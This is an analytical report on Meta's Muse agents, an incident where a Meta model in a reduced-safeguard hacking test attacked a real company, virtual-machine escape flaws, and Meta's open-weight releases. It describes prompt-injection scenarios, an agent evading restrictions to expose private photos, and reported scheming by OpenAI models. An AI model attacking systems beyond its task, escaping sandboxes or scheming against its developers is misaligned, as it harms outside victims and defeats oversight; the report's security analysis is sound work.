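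Irregular played the incident down, telling Reuters that Anthropic had disclosed the same fault in the test environment a week earlier, after Claude models hacked three organisations, and that no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" had taken place. Meta's model used an internet connection that somebody had left open, whereas an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face that summer had first exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online.

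But an open connection doesn't explain why the model attacked a real company or why nobody stopped it. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov (2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*) that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to notice such behaviour and by the lack of live monitoring. eSecurity Planet reports that Irregular notified Meta, which suggests Meta had not spotted the attack on its own.

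On 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Zuckerberg 18 questions, many of them in several parts. She asked for the model's full instructions and transcripts, and for a timeline from its first unauthorised action to the repair, including when Meta told the victim. She asked whether anyone had told the model to stay within the test, who at Meta could approve a test with reduced refusals, and whether staff had watched this one live. She also asked whether the model could have reached critical infrastructure, whether any Meta model had broken into outside systems before, and what Meta does to detect a model that tries to copy its own weights or resist a shutdown.

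Her most useful question for Meta's customers was whether the test's design, including any weakened safeguards, had encouraged the attack, and how likely similar behaviour was with the normal safeguards in place. She asked for a reply by 7 September. Meta had separately promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. It does not appear to have published a reply or a retrospective by early December. Wang did tell Axios (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026) that Meta had "meaningfully increased" its investment in safety and had not needed to pause any work.

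### What a test with reduced safeguards shows

Developers often remove a model's refusals before a hacking test, and Blunt Rochester assumes in her letter that Meta did so here. If that is right, the breach shows that the model could exploit a weakness in a real system and that it went beyond the intended targets when given a hacking task. Muse Spark 1.1 had almost always failed at full attacks in Meta's July tests, so the service it broke into was probably not well defended.

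The breach is much weaker evidence about Muse Code. A customer who asks Muse Code to fix a bug is giving a harmless task to a version of the model that still has its refusals, and approvals and a sandbox are in place unless the customer turns them off. One incident also can't show how often such attacks happen, because Meta has not said how many similar tests ended without trouble.

The test did resemble ordinary use in that its safety depended on somebody setting up a boundary correctly. A programmer who runs Muse Code with `--yolo` on a rented machine and forgets to restrict the machine's internet access makes much the same mistake as Irregular did.

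### Following a purchase through Muse

Muse, the personal agent, is much closer to OpenClaw. Katie Paul of Reuters reports that Meta modelled it on OpenClaw, and that it can connect to a person's email, calendar, payments, health apps and smart home. It keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta had planned to release Muse in April but delayed it to improve security. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Paul that the extra work had let the product "hit the minimum bar" for release.

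Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which is a software imitation of a separate computer. Sentinel, the program that checks what Muse wants to do, runs apart from it. Suppose a woman asks Muse to buy a water filter for her coffee machine. From the descriptions by Meta and Axios, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. Muse proposes to open a shop's website in its browser. Sentinel can allow the action, block it or refer it to the user. It allows this one because looking at a shop is low-risk.

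2. Muse compares filters and puts one in the basket. If the shop requires a login, Muse can use her stored password without seeing it.

3. Muse is about to pay, which is a sensitive action, so the system asks for her permission. If she doesn't answer, Muse has to wait.

4. She approves. If she pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, it generates a card number that works only once, so her real card details stay hidden.

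5. The purchase appears in an audit trail, a list of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

Suppose the shop's page contains a hidden instruction for Muse to order 20 filters. She can catch the change at the third step if she reads the request. An instruction to reveal her card number will fail because Muse doesn't have the number. A subtler attack might get Muse to type something from her emails into the box for delivery instructions. Sentinel would then have to recognise that an ordinary-looking form contained private information, which is harder than stopping a payment.

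Muse also asks before it sends an email. According to *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026), the system keeps the credentials for connected services in a separate store. When Muse uses one of these services, Sentinel inserts the real credential as the request leaves the machine. The model never holds these credentials, so an attacker who completely deceives it still can't make it disclose them.

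This design applies the main lesson of Yue's accident, in which the instruction to wait was only text in the conversation. Sentinel's rules are outside the conversation, so they remain in force however long it gets. The design also follows the Rule of Two in Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security*. Under that rule, an agent that reads untrusted pages, holds private data and acts on the outside world, as Muse does, needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

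### Flaws found before and after the launch

In the week of the launch, Meta employees were still reporting problems. One had asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Another had asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, and it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. A third employee praised Muse, telling colleagues it had been so useful on a honeymoon in Indonesia that it became "the third participant". Paul saw these accounts in internal posts. They don't show how common the failures were, but the photo incident is worrying because an agent got past the kind of limit that users are supposed to rely on.

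More serious flaws affected the virtual machines. Meta's safeguards depend on each user's machine being sealed off from the others and from Meta's internal systems. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes an internal post about "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes", meaning ways for an agent to get out of its virtual machine. According to a Meta source and internal documents, at least one of these flaws could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive company databases. The problem was escalated to Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

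Such a rush before a big launch isn't unusual, as Koebler says, and engineers found these flaws before the public could use the product. The timing is harder to defend, because the repair work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it must have continued while people were signing up. Koebler's anonymous source, who may have been unusually pessimistic, said that staff were rushing out "half-baked protections" to avoid a delay and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta told Koebler that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, and it offers outsiders $300,000, the highest reward it lists, for finding a way to escape the virtual machine.

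Thousands of OpenClaw users had left their own servers open to the internet, one of that agent's biggest weaknesses. Meta hosts Muse, so its users have no server to configure. But someone who hacks one OpenClaw installation usually gets one person's data, while an escape from one of Meta's virtual machines might give an attacker access to many other users' data. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads by late September.

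Outsiders soon found further flaws:

- On 21 September Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, showed that malicious software already running on a Mac could take control of the user's Muse agent. It changed a hidden setting in the Mac app and captured the token that proves a request comes from the user. Wardle used a hijacked session to find the location of a linked iPhone. As Columbus explains, the attack did not defeat the protections in the cloud, and Meta fixed the app within a day. A Meta executive, David Singleton, stressed that nobody could carry out the attack remotely. Wardle replied that an attacker could trick the user into pasting in the command that starts it.

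- Four days later came news of a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, with its emails and files. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's reward scheme. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) says that Meta initially gave it the third-highest of five severity levels and was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse.

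- In October researchers got into 6,800 conversations that users had shared, some of which contained internal company documents. Meta suspended the sharing feature, according to Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*.

- In November researchers described a chain of flaws that could expose a user's private chats through a single malicious web page, as reported by Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*.

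The November attack is the most troubling because visiting web pages is a large part of what Muse does. Wardle's attack needed malicious software on the victim's computer, and the October leak involved conversations that people had chosen to share with someone. None of the reports describes criminals using the flaws against real users. Several of the flaws had little to do with whether Muse asked permission before acting. Wardle's attack, for example, let the attacker give Muse orders with the user's authority.

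Meta could repair the Mac app and withdraw the sharing feature for everyone at once. The clearer warning may protect Meta from some of the blame after an accident, but it is a weaker remedy because users can't do much about a flaw in Meta's virtual machine except share less with it.

### Whether people read approval requests

Muse and all three coding agents rely to some extent on a person noticing a bad request. Claude Code used to ask for permission at every turn, and people approved roughly 93 per cent of the requests, according to Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic says that the more requests people see, the less attention they pay to each one.

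The 93 per cent figure doesn't prove this by itself. If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous and users approve 930, the 70 they refuse could include all ten dangerous ones or none. The approval rate could be high because the agent mostly proposes sensible things. A better test would hide a known number of dangerous requests among harmless ones, then measure how many of them users catch and whether users catch fewer as they review more requests.

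Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It presented the figure while explaining its new "auto mode", which automates many of the approvals. Meta's executives gave Axios the same reason for letting Muse carry out low-risk tasks without asking. Both companies sell agents that are more pleasant to use when they interrupt less. They could still be right, and most people who have clicked through a series of cookie notices will find the claim plausible.

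Judging an automatic check requires looking at both the dangerous actions it allows and the harmless ones it blocks. In a hypothetical example, a check that allows one dangerous action in ten is better than a tired user who allows five, but worse than an attentive user who allows none. A company can make the check stricter so that it allows fewer dangerous actions, but it will then block more harmless ones, and users may turn it off.

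Coding agents increasingly avoid this problem by relying on the sandbox. OpenAI argues that enforced limits make it easier to let Codex work independently, because the user is no longer trusting only "the agent's intentions". Claude Code's auto-allow setting similarly runs commands inside the sandbox without a prompt. An agent set up this way asks for approval less often than one that requests it for every command, but it may be safer because a careless click can't give it access to everything. The number of approval requests is therefore a poor measure of how permissive an agent is. A more useful measure is the worst thing the agent could do before anyone could stop it.

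### Is "permissive" the right word for Meta's agents?

By that standard, Muse Code is not a permissive agent by default. It becomes one when a user adds `--yolo`, as does Codex. Claude Code's equivalent option removes the prompts, and many users may not have set up the sandbox that would then be their main protection. Steinberger said in early 2026 that every engineer he knew ran coding agents with approvals off. If that is typical, the defaults mainly protect beginners and cautious users, and Meta is no looser than its competitors.

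Muse is harder to classify, but "ambitious" describes it better than "permissive". It can have access to more of a person's life than any coding agent needs, and it acts unprompted. But it asks before sending an email or making a purchase, whereas a typical OpenClaw installation does so only if its owner sets that up. The Mac app, which Meta released on 17 September, extends Muse from the cloud to the user's own files, messages and notes, though it requires permission first.

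An employee who connects Muse to a work account may also put the employer at risk, because Muse can then do whatever that account allows. Columbus tested Muse with a personal Google account and found that it could write to a live spreadsheet in nine seconds. Muse also built a working app for tracking business deals from seven plain-language prompts. The individual user gets an audit trail, but Columbus found no equivalent for a company's security staff. If the employee gives Muse a key to a service instead of logging in through the usual consent screen, some of the tools companies use to monitor such connections won't detect it. The tests did not show that any company had lost data this way, or whether a managed work account would have blocked Muse.

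A fairer criticism is that Meta spent months on a careful design and then rushed the launch while engineers were still fixing the safeguards meant to contain the agent. Fear for the brand can explain why Meta delayed the launch from April, added an approval step for purchases and offered a large reward for finding an escape, while competition can explain why it did not wait a few more weeks. Paul reports that Zuckerberg sees the agent as central to his plan for "personal superintelligence" and that Meta wants it to earn revenue beyond advertising. She also found that major technical and security incidents inside Meta had risen 40 per cent in a year, partly because AI was writing so much more of its code, and this made it a poor time to rush out a product that holds people's passwords.

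Customers have not punished Meta much so far. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, predicted after the August breach that developers of leading AI models would lose business because people had lost trust in the models. A month later Muse was the most downloaded free app in the United States and Canada. Most consumers had no reason to connect an app that offered to book their holidays with a hacking test at an outside contractor. Moorhead was talking about corporate buyers, who choose suppliers more slowly and have more to lose, so he may yet be right about them.

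## August to October 2026: Meta releases weights again

Five days after Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone* and Meta went back to releasing weights. On 10 August it released those of a small model, Muse Glimmer. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Meta released them nine weeks later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. In May, Wang had said Meta was keeping Muse Spark closed because it had triggered safety checks.

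### A balance of power between agents

In the essay on Meta's website, Zuckerberg begins by claiming that nobody can build a single superintelligence that is good to everyone, because people disagree about what matters and any such system would have to favour some values over others. He would rather give many people and businesses their own agents, each pursuing its user's goals, and let them check one another as competitors do in a market. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks other people raise.

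The premise is plausible, but controlling the systems themselves is still just as important. Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticizes Zuckerberg for treating AI safety as a question of who holds power. It cites revelations that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. Giving everyone an agent does not give them power if the agents don't do what their owners want.

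Zuckerberg argues that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so developers must have solved the problem by the time billions of people use and scrutinise them. But users can only judge the behaviour they see. Muse became the most downloaded free app in the United States a month after the August breach, while Meta's engineers were still repairing flaws that users did not know about. An agent can also do what its user asks and harm someone else, as Grok did when it digitally undressed strangers. Zuckerberg allows for "important legal and safety boundaries" but does not say who should set them.

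A critique titled *The Future is for Everyone Meta* says he offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also require independent audits, regulate high-risk uses or make companies liable for harm. One of its headings calls Meta's offer "a terminal to the king's computer". That fits the services in the essay, which include free versions and an auction for extra computing power, because Meta would own the computers and run the auction. The argument about concentrated power therefore supports publishing weights much better than it supports Meta's own products.

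PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising". Advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The omission matters because Zuckerberg promises an agent that understands everything its user cares about and is aligned with the user's goals instead of the company's. Advertisers would pay a lot for that knowledge, so users have reason to ask how Meta will make money from the agent before they believe the promise.

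Zuckerberg accepts that AI which improves itself could upset the balance. He imagines a system that gets 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity and so outweighs everyone else combined. He proposes that laboratories spend enough computing power on self-improvement to keep up with one another, and leave the "significant majority" for people's own purposes. But if a laboratory with 100 units of computing power gives 10 to a self-improving system that becomes 100 times as efficient, the system has the equivalent of 1,000 units and the laboratory's users have 90. Reserving most of the hardware for users therefore does little to preserve the balance unless the laboratory also passes the improvement on to them.

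### Whether defenders win when everyone has the same model

Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals, so they can get more out of the same model, and he says they will sometimes have better models too. He also says widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people find and fix its flaws. As a recent example, he cites Hugging Face, which he says relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. If he means that summer's break-in by an OpenAI agent, it is a good example, because OpenAI's keeping its best models closed did not prevent the attack, and open models helped with the repair.

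Total computing power is a poor guide to who wins, though. Banks and governments may far outspend a criminal gang, but the gang can choose to attack a small clinic that has no security staff. A fix also protects only the people who install it. OpenClaw's volunteers repaired a serious flaw before it became public, but most exposed installations were still running older versions. Zuckerberg says wide access will definitely make systems more secure once AI has made most of the world's code verifiably safe. That may be true, but criminals can use the models before then.

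For this period, Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give the US government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before its training ends, along with engineers to help repair critical systems. This head start is useful only if releasing a model to everyone at once would help attackers first, so he concedes part of the case for caution. He also warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. If officials used a checkpoint to find a flaw in water systems that took ten weeks to repair, somebody would have to decide whether to delay the release. He allows for a delay when American laboratories are more than a few months ahead, so the decision would depend on China's progress as well as on the danger.

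The argument is weaker for biology, partly because no one can distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update. Zuckerberg calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents, and notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change course if "harmful examples" emerge. A company can restrict a hosted model after the first bad case, but not weights it has already published.

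### Learning from other companies' models

Zuckerberg also wants the law to protect distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and fine-tunes a weaker model to produce similar ones. He defends "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights, so a company can guard its weights well and still lose much of their value. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation.

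If distillation works well, keeping weights closed protects a model less than it seems to, because other people can copy its abilities by asking it questions. The provider can at least watch for customers who ask suspiciously many. Safety training also may not survive distillation, since whoever makes the copy chooses which answers to keep and can leave out the refusals.

Meta stands to benefit from the principle because it trails its rivals and has more to learn from their models than they have to learn from Meta's. It also applies the principle unevenly. The licence for Muse Spark Open extends Meta's terms to the model's outputs and to models derived from it. A developer who learns from Muse Spark Open by observing it therefore takes on obligations to Meta, although the licence doesn't ban distillation.

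### What the board may decide

Zuckerberg writes that it is in nobody's interest for him or anyone else to decide alone how companies deploy superintelligence. Meta's independent directors will therefore approve the safety standards that a model must meet and check each release against them. They had less say in April, when Meta's framework had them oversee compliance and left Wang to approve launches.

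The board may still not restrain Meta much. Zuckerberg does not say whether it can stop a release that fails its review, or whether it will finish the review before a launch. A review after open weights are released is nearly useless. He acknowledges that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", and a founder who controls the shareholders' vote can replace directors who obstruct him. The board would help most if it published the criteria and its findings, because outsiders could then see when Meta overruled or ignored it. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it said the model had met the required thresholds but did not mention the board.

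### Muse Glimmer and its inferred ratings

Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. According to Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, which reproduces Meta's model card, Meta compressed the weights to about four bits each, so the language model takes up less than 20 gigabytes and can run on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The smallest version lost an average of 1 per cent of its accuracy across 15 benchmarks. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the GeForce RTX 5090, a card sold to gamers, among the supported hardware. On that card the model produces about 233 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads.

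Meta built Glimmer for agents and says the model works with OpenClaw. It trained Glimmer to confirm irreversible actions and to resist prompt injection. In one injection test, attacks still succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25.6 per cent for Google's Gemma model of similar size and 40.3 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen. Meta recommends that developers have a person confirm irreversible actions. That is sensible for all three models given these rates, but whoever runs the agent can ignore the advice.

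Glimmer did not need a risk rating under Meta's framework, because Meta considers it generally less capable than Muse Spark and so outside the definition of "frontier AI". Meta rated it anyway, as "moderate or lower" in all three areas. Only the chemistry and biology rating came from tests of Glimmer itself:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
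| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Glimmer scored similarly to other downloadable models of its size and below Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model, so Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. This standard argument from marginal risk is a good one in this case.

Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0. Version 1.0 had received "moderate or lower" in both, and Meta reasoned that Glimmer should be no more dangerous because it is broadly weaker. A comparison with version 1.1 could not have supported the same cybersecurity rating, because by July Meta could no longer rule out that version 1.1 posed a high cybersecurity risk before safeguards.

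For the model as released, the inference is reasonable. It doesn't depend on Glimmer's refusals, because Meta based the earlier rating on what Muse Spark could do before safeguards. Fine-tuning is a bigger problem, because anyone can train Glimmer on a large collection of hacking exercises, whereas nobody outside Meta could retrain Muse Spark 1.0. "Broadly weaker" describes an average over many subjects, so a version of Glimmer trained for hacking could still beat Muse Spark at it. OpenAI's staff spent considerable effort training gpt-oss on hacking exercises and hardly improved it, which suggests that the gain would be modest. But gpt-oss is a different model, and Glimmer's card doesn't describe a comparable test.

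The loss-of-control rating carries over even less well to open weights. Under Meta's framework, the rating depends on whether a model could defeat two controls, evaluation before launch and monitoring afterwards, but a model running on a home computer may not be monitored at all. Glimmer is probably too weak for this to matter, but the same reasoning would be unsafe for a stronger model.

Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence lets people alter the model, rename it and sell it. On Hugging Face, arpecious offers a model named *Optime-30B* with Glimmer's model card attached. The page does not establish whether anyone changed the weights. A card describing Meta's safety training can stay on a model that has lost that training, so users may learn little from the card about the model they download.

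### Muse Spark Open

The October release differed because it came from the model Meta had refused to publish. PyTorch says Muse Spark Open is built on the August version of Muse Spark and shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had launched as a hosted service in September. The released model was therefore close to Meta's recent best.

*Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports benchmark results that support Meta's description of Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model. It scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agents, roughly double the score of the next American model. Chinese open-weight models were better at coding. Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 76.4 for Muse Spark Open. But Muse Spark Open beat every rival Meta listed on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which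 of 220 tools a task requires. This skill is useful both to an office assistant and to an agent attacking an unfamiliar network.

The model is too big for most home computers, but a small firm could run it. The two Apple desktops in Meta's demonstration can hold all 816 gigabytes, and they are fast enough because each token requires reading only the 42 billion active parameters, or 42 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta gives the memory speed of each machine as 1.2 terabytes a second, so reading 42 gigabytes takes about 0.035 seconds. If the two machines take turns, that allows at most about 29 tokens a second, compared with one or two if every token required reading all the weights. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* also offers a version converted to about four bits per weight, which would roughly halve the memory required.

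Riley describes the commercial limit in Meta's licence more narrowly than Lambert did. He says a company needs a separate agreement only if it sells the model as a hosted service and its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months. On that reading, Meta was mainly protecting itself from firms that might resell the model in competition with Meta's own service.

Riley also reports that Meta forbids military uses and uses in critical infrastructure. Zuckerberg had argued in August that people need capable models to secure the systems everyone relies on. Under this licence, an electricity company may have to ask Meta before it uses Muse Spark Open to protect its network. The ban could still prevent a careless operator from letting an agent run a power station, but it restricts defenders more than attackers, who won't ask for permission.

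### What changed between May and October

Meta's release post describes one change to the model, additional safety training to make it more robust without the protections on Meta's servers. In April, without those protections, Muse Spark had complied with most of a set of social-engineering scenarios that Meta's complete service almost always refused. The great majority of people who download the model probably never alter it, and better refusals would help with ordinary misuse by this group.

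Meta based its April rating of Muse Spark as high-risk in chemistry and biology on what the model could do before safeguards, and training a model to refuse does not remove those capabilities. PyTorch announced tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, and an attacker can use them to remove the new refusals, as Lermen and colleagues had done with Llama 2. A much larger model would cost more to retrain, but that would hardly deter the well-funded attackers whom Meta's framework considers.

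Meta's rules had also changed, at least in name. In August, the card for Muse Glimmer still cited the April policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In October, Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds of a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The April policy required Meta to train a copy of a model on dangerous tasks before publishing the original's weights. The most relevant result in Meta's documents is therefore the retrained copy's performance in chemistry and biology, since an attacker can undo the behaviour that most other safety tests measure.

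The release post contains no such figure. In it, Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", refers readers to the model card for detailed results, and promises a full evaluation report later. Meta also published its report on the original Muse Spark after launch, but it could have withdrawn that model if outsiders had found a serious mistake. Because Meta cannot recall the weights of Muse Spark Open, the full report can affect only the next release.

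By August, models from other developers had improved enough that anyone could download one with about as much knowledge of virology and human pathogens as Muse Spark, which Meta had withheld. In the table above, Kimi K3 scored 48.0 per cent on virology and 59.6 per cent on human pathogens. Muse Spark had scored 49.7 and 55.7 per cent in April on what appear to be the same tests. This strengthens the case that publishing Muse Spark would add little danger in biology, although Meta's April framework did not let the company count rival models in its favour.

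In its release post, Meta does not mention Wang's explanation in May or say which of these changes resolved his concerns. The extra training, the new framework and the stronger rivals could each have contributed to the decision to release the weights. Commercial interests could have contributed too, because by October Meta had a better product to sell.

### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

Kitson reported that Wang cited security and performance as his reasons for keeping Meta's strongest models closed. Security is easy to understand, since a stronger model can usually do more damage and Meta has no better model to compare it with. Performance is vaguer, and may mean that the model runs best on Meta's own equipment or that Meta does not want to give competitors its best results.

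Meta released the weights of a weaker model but kept Muse Wonder closed. This fits the essay's promise of access better than its warnings about central control, because Meta alone decides who may use Muse Wonder and on what terms. OpenAI did the same in 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss but kept GPT-5 closed.

The October releases are slightly better evidence of Meta's motives than its April decision. Meta could have kept selling Muse Spark 1.2 and published nothing larger than Glimmer if it had cared only about revenue, or waited for its full evaluation report if it had cared only about preventing misuse. Its choice suggests that it will accept some risk and some lost sales to be the leading American publisher of weights, provided it has a better model to sell. Constantin noted in September that Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, so developers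 can't count on a fixed delay.

### The same errand at Meta and at home

Suppose a man wants an agent to read several years of medical letters, find the bills he paid twice, and email the hospital for a refund. He could use Muse, or run Muse Spark Open on his own machines in any harness he likes. One of the letters contains a hidden instruction to send the whole folder to a stranger.

| | Muse, hosted by Meta | Muse Spark Open, run at home |
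|---|---|---|
| Where the letters go | Meta's cloud | Nowhere, until the agent sends something |
| What could stop the hidden instruction | The model's training, Sentinel, and a request for approval before Muse sends an email | The model's training, and any approvals or sandbox he has switched on |
| Who could notice if he were forging bills instead | Meta, the email provider and the hospital | The email provider and the hospital |
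| Who can stop the agent | He or Meta | He can; the email provider can close his account |
| Who repairs a flaw | Meta, for every user | He does, or somebody whose fix he installs |

A careful person can make the setup in the second column nearly as safe for himself as the one in the first by blocking all outgoing connections except one to his email provider and having the harness ask before it sends anything. Most people will have these protections only if the harness provides them by default, as Muse Code's sandbox does for programmers.

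In return he gains a good deal of privacy. Axios noted in August that Meta's policies allowed it to train its systems on nearly everything people said to Meta AI, though the company had recently added an incognito mode. Someone might reasonably hesitate to give such a company ten years of medical letters. Even when run locally, the agent still reveals some information whenever it searches the web or sends a message.

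He also gains independence, because Meta can't raise the price, suspend his account or replace the model with one that behaves differently. A clinic that has tested one version on its own records can keep using that version for years. People who live under a hostile government, or who work for one of Meta's competitors, may value this more than better refusals.

Meta's promised private mode would offer some of the same privacy on Meta's own servers, since not even Meta could see the contents. Like open weights, this encryption would leave Meta less able to notice forged bills. But if a victim complained, Meta could still shut down a private agent, which it could not do with a copy of Muse Spark Open.

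### European and American rules

The European Union allows developers to publish weights. Its AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from those duties, though their developers must still have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against attacks, though there is little left to protect once the weights are public.

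The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest Llama 3.1 passed that mark. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would therefore reach the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a leading developer. Even below the threshold, its licence would probably disqualify it from the exemption. Muse Glimmer has a better claim, because it would reach the threshold only after about 56 trillion tokens and has a standard open-source licence. Because the strongest models lose the exemption whatever their licence, the European rules give Meta little reason to release them under a more open one.

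The US government has been more welcoming. In 2024, NTIA advised against restricting open weights, and in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish them while leaving the decision to each developer. In August 2026, Axios reported that policymakers were still debating the wider question of how much control they should have over increasingly powerful models.

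In the essay, Meta asks the government to loosen the rules on training data, protect distillation, and let Americans keep using foreign open-weight models, while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. Zuckerberg thinks a ban on foreign models would leave Americans with worse tools and concentrate power further. He also wants to replace fixed reviews before release with cooperation between the laboratories and the government, so that officials can examine checkpoints with little delay to releases. If officials missed a danger in a hosted model, they could still ask the company to restrict it after launch, but with open weights, examining the checkpoint would be their only chance to act before copies spread.

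## What the record of misuse and defence shows by December 2026

Officials may get only one chance to examine an open-weight model before copies spread and nobody can withdraw its abilities. But defenders usually have some warning of what it will be able to do, because a closed model with similar abilities has often been in use for months. That warning lasts as long as the capability lag between closed and open models.

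### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have made their own estimates. AISI published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also published by Epoch AI, gives the most recent figure for hacking.

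| Measured by | Ability tested | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | The leaders of January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested April 2026) | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
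| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores probably overstate the open models' ability. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself.

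It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's average rose by a month, while AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. In October a new Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's closed Muse Wonder on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Its weights have since become available for download. One index is not enough to show that open models have caught up, but it would be risky for defenders to count on a six-month lag.

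The leading open models in these tests all come from China, and the lead has changed often. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model of June 2026, but Kimi K3 overtook it at hacking in July, and GLM-5.3 took the lead at hacking in August. Because several companies are so close together, restraint by any one of them would lengthen the lag only a little.

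Anthropic tried to use the lag in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, only to selected defenders. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By September the researchers judged that an open model had similar capabilities, so the head start lasted about five months. It helped the invited organisations directly, but everyone else benefited only when they installed a supplier's fix for a flaw the defenders had found.

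### Crimes traced to open models

The evidence of harm is clearest for sexual imagery. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child abuse material, reported finding 20,254 AI-generated images that users of one dark-web forum had posted in a single month. Its analysts judged that 2,978 of them broke British law. The charity noted that offenders could download everything they needed and make images offline, where nobody would detect them. Openness plainly contributed to the harm, because a company hosting the model could have refused the requests or reported the customer. But the finding concerns image generators, so it is little evidence about language models such as Muse Spark Open.

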